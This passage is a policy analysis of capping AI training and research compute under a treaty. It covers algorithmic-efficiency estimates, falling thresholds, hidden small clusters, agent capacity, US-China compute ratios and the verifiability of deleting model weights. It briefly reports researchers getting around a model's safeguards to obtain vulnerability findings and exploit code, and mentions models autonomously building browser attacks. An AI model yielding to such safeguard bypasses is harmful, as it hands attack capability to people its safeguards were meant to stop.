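Researchers account for better algorithms by using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen date. Suppose a developer trains a model in 2026 with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, using algorithms six times as efficient as those of 2025. The model's effective compute is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 terms, because training an equally capable model with 2025 algorithms would have taken that much. Under a treaty that caps only training compute, effective compute can still rise as algorithms improve.

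### Estimating the gain

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a fixed result and compare how much compute it took in different years. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) did this for AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. By 2019, developers could match it with 44 times fewer operations, an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year. The paper warns that 44 may greatly understate progress, because the method only works for things the old algorithm could already do. For a new capability, the old algorithm might have needed so much compute that the comparison would mean little.

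Later studies treat algorithmic progress as a remainder. They work out how much of the rise in capability came from larger training runs and attribute the rest to better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists estimate productivity. In the simplest version,

capability = A × T,

where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Dividing measured capability by T gives A.

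*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) analysed hundreds of models and estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an objection that this total may be about ten times too high, because the models with the most compute also tend to have the best algorithms. That correction would lower the yearly gain to about twofold.

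Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) gives a higher estimate, with the compute needed for a given capability falling about sixfold a year. The estimate comes from comparing models from different years using the statistical method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index.

That figure is uncertain, partly because it depends on which models one compares. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a forum post, examines how much less compute later models need to match earlier leading ones and suggests a 60-fold yearly gain. A commenter objected that this result depends mainly on two or three models, chiefly Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely believed to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, so others could match them with far less. Progress among the most efficient developers would be much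 slower than 60-fold a year.

### Why answers get cheaper even faster

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop that was much faster than the average.

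These are the costs of running a model, and several things can lower them without making training more efficient. Chips get cheaper per operation, operators learn to serve more users on each chip, and competition pushes prices down. A developer can also cut running costs by using more compute for training. The earlier example model, with 500 billion weights, took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train on 10 trillion tokens of text. Suppose a model half that size could match it after training on three times as much text. Training the smaller model would take 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 50% more, but it would need only half as many operations for each token it produced.

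The 13-fold figure is therefore the wrong rate for judging a cap on training runs. It is more relevant to a limit on inference, although falling chip prices would not affect a limit that counted operations.

### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capability, though he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish later confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong.

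California's law applies only to models above 10^26 FLOP, so a developer could advance the frontier without ever reaching the threshold. Many of these Claude models used considerably less than that, though the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP may still cover most of them. The two proposed treaties with bans at 10^27 FLOP would have allowed all of them.

The disclosure also suggests that a secret project would need less hardware than many people assumed. About 7,900 H100s, running for a year at 40% of their maximum speed, can perform 10^26 operations. That is roughly one in 2,000 of the H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025. The commenter backslashN calls this really bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. One of them, Plan A, would publish better algorithms on the assumption that inspectors were monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. Another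 commenter concludes that a pause under Plan A could not last as long as its designers hoped.

However, Kaplan's statement covers most of the models, and the largest may be exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could have used more than 10^26 FLOP without contradicting the statement. He considers a figure of 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5.0 and guesses that a run planned for January 2027 will use about 1.5 × 10^27. If the most dangerous abilities appear only at that size, a limit of 10^26 could still block them for a while. But Nesov thinks that methods developed in 2026 may reduce the compute needed by another factor of three, so a model as capable as Fable 5.0 would need only 10^26 FLOP.

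### The arithmetic of a shrinking limit

A treaty meant to hold capability at the level of a 10^26 FLOP run would have to lower its limit as algorithms improved. If efficiency grows g-fold a year, the limit after t years is

10^26 / g^t.

The table shows the formula's results for the sixfold estimate and for a more cautious threefold one. It also shows how many H100s it would take to complete a run at the limit in one year, again at 40% of their maximum speed.

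| Years after signing | Limit if efficiency grows sixfold a year (FLOP) | H100s needed | Limit if efficiency grows threefold a year (FLOP) | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 7,900 | 10^26 | 7,900 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1,300 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 2,600 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 220 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 880 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 37 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 290 |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 6 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 98 |
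| 5 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 1 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 33 |

Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unregistered, can perform about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year. After about three and a half years of algorithmic progress at the sixfold rate, or a little over five and a half years at the threefold rate, that would be enough to train a model as capable as the original limit allowed. Progress at a twofold rate would reach that point after about nine years, and at a 60-fold rate after about 18 months.

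These cuts would only keep capability constant. To halve effective compute every year while algorithms improve sixfold a year, a treaty would have to lower its limit 12-fold a year. If it left the limit at 10^26 FLOP, effective compute could grow 216-fold in three years. Scher and colleagues start with a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which is 100 times lower. Better algorithms would offset that difference in about two and a half years at the sixfold rate, or four years at the threefold rate.

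### Algorithms that need scale

The table assumes that a better algorithm helps a small training run as much as a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption. They define the gain from a new algorithm as a function f(C). If the old algorithm needs C operations to reach a given performance, the new one needs C / f(C). If f is the same at every scale, a single number such as "sixfold" fully describes progress. If f grows with C, some of the apparent progress depends on having more compute.

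They first took a small Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, and replaced its modern components one at a time. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the improvements they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain over an older design called an LSTM, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold.

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes. The Transformer needed about eight times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better level. Extrapolating to the compute used in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the switch to Transformers and a better rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of training text, both of which help more in larger runs. For small runs, the researchers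 can account for less than a 100-fold gain since 2012.

This is a long extrapolation, because their largest model had only 29 million weights. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for a similar effect in published results and judged it negligible. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right, the table overstates how fast a limit must fall. Researchers measured past progress while the compute used for notable models was growing about fourfold a year, and some of the measured gain would have come from that growth. Lowering the limit would have the opposite effect, because an algorithm that saves a lot of compute at 10^26 FLOP may save much less at 10^23. The owner of 16 hidden chips would then benefit less from published algorithms than the table implies.

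*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme version, in which

capability = min(A, T) × T.

If T is fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A to 200 adds nothing, because there is not enough compute to make use of the better algorithm. If capability worked this way, a cap on training compute would eventually stop progress. But the paper also suggests another explanation for the evidence, which is that developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have ever more compute. Under a cap, they would have good reason to look for algorithms that work well at small scale instead.

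In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) also doubts that the effect is large. The paper considers what happens when AI research continues with roughly constant compute, as it would under a fixed cap. In an invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the measured gain is about 3.3-fold. Without the extra compute, the new algorithms give a 2.5-fold gain. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress over similarly short periods, in which compute doesn't grow much, and so overstate it only slightly. Companies have not published the data that would settle this.

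Effective compute is hard to use as a treaty unit because the measured gain from better algorithms depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues show that progress can look exponential when measured against one older algorithm and zero against another. Negotiators would have to agree on a reference algorithm and a scale.

### Experiments and AI researchers

A cap on research compute, unlike one on training runs alone, would also slow the search for better algorithms. How much it would do so depends on how easily researchers can manage without experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

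software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

The 15% cap on capabilities research described earlier would cut a company's research compute by a factor of 4.4. By this formula, progress would fall to about half its former rate. The company could recover the lost speed by using about 3.4 times as much research labour, which would be hard with human researchers but may be possible with AI.

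METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best public evidence on how much AI already contributes. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmark scores. When it included other developers' models, it got 1.4 times.

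METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although AI cannot yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

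In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from this that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. If algorithmic efficiency sped up by the same factor, a sixfold yearly gain would become 6^1.7, or about 21-fold. The limit in the table would then fall to the level of 16 H100s in about two years instead of three and a half. This estimate is rough at best, because METR measured test performance, which depends on more than training efficiency.

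The 1.7 figure is also disputed. An earlier forum post, *My picture of the present in AI*, estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of the labour and experiments also need compute. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more compute for experiments. Counting that compute separately reduces AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration to less than half. If nostalgebraist is right about reinforcement learning, the speed-up may largely be a one-time gain. METR itself thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

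If Tadepalli is right, governments have a stronger case for limiting research compute as well as training runs, because experiments would be an important cause of the acceleration and inspectors could see the chips that run them. Better data on how Anthropic divides its compute would help test the argument. METR had planned to check the split between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway.

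Even a strict cap on research compute would still allow some algorithmic improvements. Westover and Sheffield treat work that needs very little compute as negligible, and the evidence partly supports them, since Gundlach and colleagues found that many small changes to Transformers added up to less than a tenfold gain. But even a tenfold gain would use up about 15 months of a treaty's schedule at the sixfold rate. To prevent it, a government would have to restrict ideas, which inspectors cannot count, for example by banning certain kinds of research or publication.

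### Lowering the limit over time

A compute treaty could include a schedule of falling limits, much as START I lowered its ceilings in stages, but errors in the schedule would compound. Suppose negotiators assume that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year and the true rate is sixfold. After three years, the limit will be eight times too high. If they make the opposite mistake, it will be eight times too low, and developers will have given up useful models for no reason.

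Regular reviews would reduce this problem, but they would have to be frequent. Permitted effective compute could grow sixfold between annual reviews and by about 57% between quarterly ones. The reviewers would also need information that companies guard closely. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic did not let METR describe them publicly. Companies bound by the same limit would have reason to understate their progress, since a high estimate would lower the limit for all of them.

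A treaty could lower the limit whenever a permitted model scored above an agreed level on a capability index, so that no one would need to estimate efficiency. This would correct errors in the limit without revealing how the developer had trained the model. However, the correction would come only after training, and hidden abilities could delay it further.

The political difficulty would grow as the limit fell and affected more organisations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports a dispute over a draft American bill that would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, objected that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said that leading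 models used about 10^27 FLOP, 100 times the proposed threshold. Four days later, Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models had used less than a tenth of that amount. Sacks therefore probably overstated the gap between the threshold and the frontier, but his worry about smaller companies would apply more strongly to a treaty whose limit kept falling.

The 7,900 H100s that could reach the original limit in a year would cost about $250 million at the 2025 prices Scher and colleagues give, so few organisations could afford them. If the limit were lowered sixfold each year, after two years a run at the limit would need only 220 H100s, worth about $7 million. Inspectors would then have to watch many universities and ordinary companies, and a ban on larger training runs would affect people who had never tried to build a frontier model.

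## What a country loses when it gives up compute

A cap on training runs affects only future models, but a country that gave up chips would also lose some of the work its existing models do. How much capability it would lose depends on whether the word means how able the best model is or how much work all the running copies can do together, because a cut in chips affects the two very differently.

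The earlier example model has 500 billion weights, which fill one terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 can hold one copy. A country with 130,000 H100s could run 10,000 copies. If it destroyed 90% of the chips, it could run only 1,000, and its total output would fall by 90% the same day. But those 1,000 copies would have the same weights and could give the same answers as before. Halving a stock of chips is more like sending home half of a large staff who all have the same skills than like halving a stock of warheads, which roughly halves the number of targets it can hit.

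Some dangerous tasks need very little compute. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test of GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download. The model built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, without human help. A country could give up 99% of its chips and still have enough to build many such attacks. Checking all the software the country relies on would take far more copies of the model, so a cut might weaken its defences more than its ability to attack.

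A moderate cut would not stop a country from training new models at today's scale. If China has about 10% of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, it has about 1.6 million. Half of those, running together at 40% of maximum speed, could perform 10^26 operations in under four days, and Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer operations than that. A run would take longer in practice because the chips are in many places and have many owners. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) notes that even American companies used only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models.

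Much of the world's AI compute does not belong to the leading developers. According to Epoch AI, the likely users of the rest are smaller language-model companies, people running open-weight models, and developers of image generators, recommender systems, robots and biology models. A government that had to give up half its chips would presumably take them from these users first. Half of the American total would still be more than three times OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025.

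### What a smaller training run costs

A deep enough cut would shrink training runs too. The best-known estimate of the effect comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained Transformers with up to 1.5 billion weights and found that loss, the average error in predicting text, fell smoothly as training compute C grew:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

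C₀ is a constant that depends partly on how the developer splits text into tokens. Under this formula, dividing compute by k multiplies the loss by k^0.05. Halving compute therefore raises the loss by 3.5%, and a thousandfold cut raises it by 41%.

The formula implies that enough compute would reduce the loss almost to zero. Kaplan and colleagues knew that this could not be right, since nobody can predict every word of a text. Later versions add a floor, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains:

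L = floor + a × C^(−α)

Changing compute then changes only the part of the loss above the floor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fitted both versions to the same newer training runs, which gives some idea of how much the choice matters.

| Fit | Exponent | Rise after halving compute | Rise after a thousandfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 runs, no floor | 0.050 | 3.5% | 41% |
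| 2026 runs, no floor | 0.044 | 3.1% | 36% |
| 2026 runs, floor of 0.99 | 0.065 | 4.6% of the part above the floor | 57% of the part above the floor |

By the last row, a model's loss would rise from 2 to 2.05 if compute were halved and to 2.57 if it were cut a thousandfold. The paper also found that one exponent does not describe all scales well. Its estimate of the exponent for large runs is only about 0.032, which would mean that halving compute raises loss by about 2%. The exact figure is uncertain, but loss responds slowly to compute in all these fits.

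A small rise in loss can make a big difference to a task or none at all, depending on which tokens it affects. Suppose the loss rises by 0.03. If the rise is the same for every token, the model gives each correct token about 3% less probability than before, which few users would notice. If the whole rise falls on one token in a hundred, the model gives those correct tokens about a twentieth of their earlier probability, and they might be the tokens that decide the next step of a proof.

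Long tasks also magnify small differences between models. If any error causes the whole task to fail, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes it only 13% of the time. On a single-step task, the two models are almost equally good.

The loss also depends on how hard the task is for the model. On the curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a slope of 1, losing one unit of ability lowers a model's score from 50% to 27% on a benchmark whose difficulty matched its original ability. On a benchmark five units easier, the score falls only from 99.3% to 98.2%. A country that had to train smaller models might therefore lose much of its work on the hardest scientific problems but notice little difference in routine office work.

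Reinforcement learning further weakens the connection between loss and capability. OpenAI's o3 outscored GPT-4.5 although its loss was about 3% higher, which is close to the increase estimated in 2020 for halving compute. A negotiator could know exactly how much a compute cut would raise the loss and still not know which abilities the other side was giving up.

Better algorithms would also make up for part of the cut. At the sixfold yearly rate, they would offset a halving of training compute in under five months and a thousandfold cut in just under four years. The thousandfold cut may take longer to offset, because some algorithms work well only in large runs. Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model's weights for each token. In this example, the design makes training 4 times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP but only 1.1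 times as efficient at 10^20. Going from the larger run to the smaller one would therefore cut training compute 100,000-fold and effective compute about 364,000-fold.

### Buying better answers with more tokens

Operators can also use chips to get better answers from an existing model, for example by letting it reason longer before it answers, so the ability of the best model depends partly on the number of chips. The example model needs about 10^12 FLOP per token, so an answer with 1,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 10^15 FLOP and one with 100,000 tokens takes about 10^17. The longer answer may be better, but it uses as much compute as a hundred of the shorter ones.

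Another way is to run many attempts at once. If a model solves a problem on 10% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. With 40 attempts it is 98.5%. An operator who had enough chips for 40 attempts and lost half of them would therefore lose about 11 percentage points, but one who started with enough for 400 would lose almost nothing. This method works only if the operator has a way to identify the right answer, such as a program that checks proofs.

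Agents use both methods, so they take a lot of compute to run. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, a post on Nvidia's blog (Koparkar, 2026), cites data showing that agents use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. An agent studying a company for an investor might search databases and news, ask a second agent to value the company, and then write a recommendation. The text from each step becomes input for the next. According to SemiAnalysis, which benchmarks AI chips, these long sessions take up so much of a chip's fast memory that operators have to move some of the data to slower storage.

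A model that costs more to run does not reliably score higher than a cheaper one. The newsletter *AI #172* reports results from Agents' Last Exam, a test built from real projects in 55 occupations. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Composer 2.5 performed about equally well, but cost about $15.70, $3.80 and $1.33 per task respectively. For the same money, a user could run almost 12 times as many tasks on Composer 2.5 as on Fable 5. These figures do not show how much any one model would improve with more tokens. METR researchers suspect that this improvement also differs between models.

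After a cut in compute, a government could reserve long reasoning and many attempts for the questions it cared about most, such as weapons design or AI research, and give everyone else shorter answers. The quality of its best answers would then hardly change until the cut was very deep.

### Agents as a unit

A treaty could try to limit the total amount of work directly, using deployed inference as its unit. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, show how one might estimate deployed inference. They started from projected shipments of high-speed memory from 2025 to 2027, because memory limits how many AI chips factories can make. They calculated how many Nvidia GB300 chips that memory could supply, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run at once. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model.

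They found that the chips could run enough top-tier agents to match the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers. A week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes about 40, so matching those hours would take roughly 33 million to 170 million agents running around the clock. The comparison covers only hours worked. It doesn't account for the agents' speed, which can be much greater than a person's, or the quality of their work, which varies.

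Unlike points on a capability index, agent-hours can be added together. But Li and Bye also estimate that the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model. That is 11 to 57 times as many as with the top models. A treaty would need to weight each model's hours, and nobody knows how many hours of a weaker model's work equal one hour of a stronger model's. No number of the weaker model's hours would be enough for a task that only the stronger model can do.

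The number of agents per chip is also rising quickly. Li estimated 4.6-fold growth in agent capacity and 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit computing power for the year to mid-2026, so each unit of computing power could run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. A ceiling on operations per second would not have covered that increase. At the 4.6-fold rate, a country that gave up half its capacity would regain it in about five and a half months, unless the treaty also restricted new chips.

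A limit on electricity would go out of date faster still. Koparkar reports Nvidia's own measurements, in which its Vera Rubin system does up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as the previous system. This is a manufacturer's best case, but a third of that gain would let a country cut its power use by 90% and still do the same work.

How much a country would lose by giving up the agents depends on demand for them. Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. If so, every chip given up leaves some customers without service. Li and Bye warn that the chips now on order could instead produce a glut of agents. In that case, the country would lose very little by giving up its first chips, and its government could offer them as a concession.

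### Nine to one

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. It argues that the United States could accept slowing its AI research because this advantage matters more than a few months' lead in models.

Other estimates are a little lower or higher. RAND estimated that the United States had 77% of the world's compute in 2025 and China had 12%, a ratio of about six to one. Epoch AI's import figures give about seven to one, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives ten to one. Dan Wang's *America and China*, in the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, also gives about seven to one, but puts American laboratories only six to nine months ahead. Chinese companies have come close to American ones in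 model ability with a small fraction of the chips, but they cannot run nearly as many copies of their models.

Parrack calculates what would happen if China spent half its compute on AI research. If China had 1 unit of compute and the United States had 9, China would use 0.5 for research and have 0.5 left to run agents. The United States could match China's research with 0.5 of its own and have 8.5 left, 17 times as much as China. With RAND's ratio, it would have about 12 times as much.

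The same units can show what different cuts would do.

| Cut | United States | China | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1 | 9 to 1 | 8 |
| Both give up half | 4.5 | 0.5 | 9 to 1 | 4 |
| Both give up 0.5 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 17 to 1 | 8 |
| The United States alone gives up 89% | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 | 0 |

Equal percentage cuts keep the ratio the same, but whether they remove equal strength depends on what the compute is for. If each country cares mainly about how many more agents its rival has, halving helps China, because the American surplus falls from 8 to 4. But halving can hurt China far more if each country needs a minimum amount. For illustration, if protecting a country's essential computer networks takes 0.6 units, then after both sides give up half, the United States still has 3.9 to spare, while China can no longer protect its networks fully.

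The United States could rightly object that it had destroyed nine times as many chips as China, and China could rightly object that it had lost compute it could not spare. The gap of six to nine months between their best models would hardly have changed.

The kind of chip matters too. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* estimates that matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s might take 300,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips. A treaty that converted chips by computing power would count the two clusters as roughly equal, although the Huawei cluster would use more electricity and be harder to run.

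### Will compute matter more?

Parrack argues that a compute advantage will be worth more as AI improves, because chips will increasingly supply labour as well as equipment. Tadepalli's formula for software progress, which has exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, shows how this could happen. If people do all the work, halving compute slows progress by 27%, since the number of researchers stays the same. If AI agents do all the work, and their number is proportional to compute, halving compute also halves the labour, and progress slows by 50%. A nine-to-one advantage in compute would make research 2.7 times as fast with the same number of human researchers, and nine times as fast with AI agents.

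The second case is too simple, because research does not divide neatly among a thousand copies of the same model, which may pursue the same idea. Parrack allows for this and estimates that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese one would do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. Outside research, the advantage would be closer to the full nine to one, because separate jobs in the economy or the armed forces are easier to divide among copies. Parrack suggests that the United States could put several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker.

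One objection is that China could pool its compute while American companies kept competing. According to Epoch AI, China's total AI compute at the end of 2025 roughly equalled OpenAI's. A single national project could therefore match OpenAI, even though China was far behind the United States overall.

A broader objection is that more agents do not automatically make a country stronger. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why people treat models as decisive when manufacturing, energy, minerals, logistics and alliances also matter. Nine times as many agents could design nine times as many drones, but a country with few factories could not build them. On this view, a country could give up much of its compute before it lost much military or economic power. The objection would weaken if AI could run factories and laboratories itself instead of depending on people and machines to carry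 out its plans.

AI might also speed up its own development without more chips. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes a loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, which in turn produces more capable AI. The METR assessment counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless compute grows faster too. Davidson still finds it plausible that a shortage of compute would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.

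If Davidson's cap is real, a country that gave up chips would lower its own maximum speed for as long as the chips were gone. If there is no cap, the country would lose time at first, but its remaining agents could make up much of the loss by finding better algorithms. A rival that had kept more chips would make the same discoveries sooner.

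## Whether model weights and know-how can be given up

A country that destroyed most of its chips would still have its models' weights and people who knew how to train new models. Weights are the closest thing AI has to a warhead, because they are a distinct object that carries the capability. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the weights and the model's architecture, the design that determines how the weights are used, together make up the entire working model. A treaty might therefore let each country keep a fixed number of models above some level of ability and require it to delete the rest.

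Weights are also a more stable unit of capability than chips or training compute. Algorithmic progress does not change an existing weight file, although its owner can increase the model's capability by training it further or letting it reason for longer. Weights fall short on the other tests of a good unit.

### One model, thousands of copies

The example model described earlier takes up one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit connection can copy in about 13 minutes. A large service needs thousands of copies to operate, and the company would also have backups and checkpoints, which are versions saved during training in case a run fails.

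A treaty would therefore have to count different models instead of copies, and it is hard to say when two models are different. A developer can store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which shrinks the file to a quarter of its size and usually makes the model slightly worse. The developer can also train the model slightly further, which changes the weights but hardly changes what the model can do. Inspectors could recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, but altering a single weight produces a different hash.

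Counting models by product name is no more reliable. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners for cyber defence. A treaty could count them as one model or two. If it counted two, Anthropic could give up Fable 5 without losing any of the underlying capability.

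Deletion is even harder to verify than the count. An inspector can watch a technician erase a model's weights but cannot confirm that no other copy exists. Hidden warheads raise a similar problem, but each one contains plutonium or enriched uranium, so inspectors can compare the amount a country produced with the amount it can show them. Copying weights uses up no material, so inspectors cannot make a similar comparison. A hidden copy could be on a drive in a safe, and if encrypted, it would look like random data.

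A hidden copy of the weights cannot run without chips, so inspectors can look for the chips. But the example model needs only 13 H100s, and Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would leave clusters of up to 16 unregistered. The 13 chips have 1,040 gigabytes of memory in total, which is also under the draft's memory limit. One or two secret copies could not replace a national AI industry, but they might be enough for a narrow task such as attacking software.

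Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them, because anyone may have downloaded the file. The American dispute over Fable 5 provides some recent evidence of how much ability is already out of reach. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then found that many of the weaker models it tested, including Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all of them could write the same exploit code. Kimi comes from Moonshot, a Chinese company that has published the weights of earlier Kimi models, so an order to an American company could not have removed this ability from the world.

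Anthropic wanted the restrictions lifted, so it had an interest in finding this. It also says that Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Deleting such a model could still remove valuable ability, but only the part that openly released models lack, and that part shrinks with each new open release.

### Learning from a model's answers

A rival can acquire much of what a model can do without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a trained model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The second model learns from worked examples instead of having to discover solutions by trial and error.

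DeepSeek measured the effect in its 2025 paper on R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights. It trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with R1. One of these models, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek trained the same starting model with large-scale reinforcement learning instead of on these examples, it solved 47%.

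DeepSeek distilled its own model, but a company can also try to distill a competitor's model by posing as an ordinary customer. The Harvard essay notes that Anthropic has often accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of extracting capabilities through systematic questioning. These accusations do not establish how much the laboratories gained. A developer can make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts or hiding the model's reasoning, but it still has to show customers the answers they pay for.

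Distillation would also weaken a promise to delete. Before erasing a model, a government could save 800,000 of its answers. At 5,000 tokens each, they would come to 4 billion tokens, or about 16 gigabytes of ordinary text, which is less than 2% of the size of the example model's file. Training another model with 500 billion weights on that text would take

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^9) = 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

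That is about an eighth of the further training Scher and colleagues would allow for existing models. The government would need a reasonably good model to start from, and the result would probably be weaker than the original, especially on tasks the saved answers did not cover.

American lawyers have begun to debate whether giving someone access to a model amounts to handing it over. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the June order appeared to be the first to treat a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The Harvard essay expects the government to cite distillation as a reason why access is equivalent to release. It calls the argument weak, because export rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude compiled software, even though a determined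 expert can partly reconstruct the source code. Even if that legal reasoning is sound, a treaty that counted only files would miss capability that spread through a model's answers.

### Withdrawing, deleting and remaking

"Giving up" a model can mean withdrawing it from service, deleting it, or losing the ability to make it again. Of these, only withdrawal has happened to a frontier model on government orders.

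On 12 June 2026, three days after the release, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all customers and left its older models running.

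Some users lost capability during the withdrawal. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that it weakened the cyber defences of American allies. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic could restore access that quickly only because it had kept the weights.

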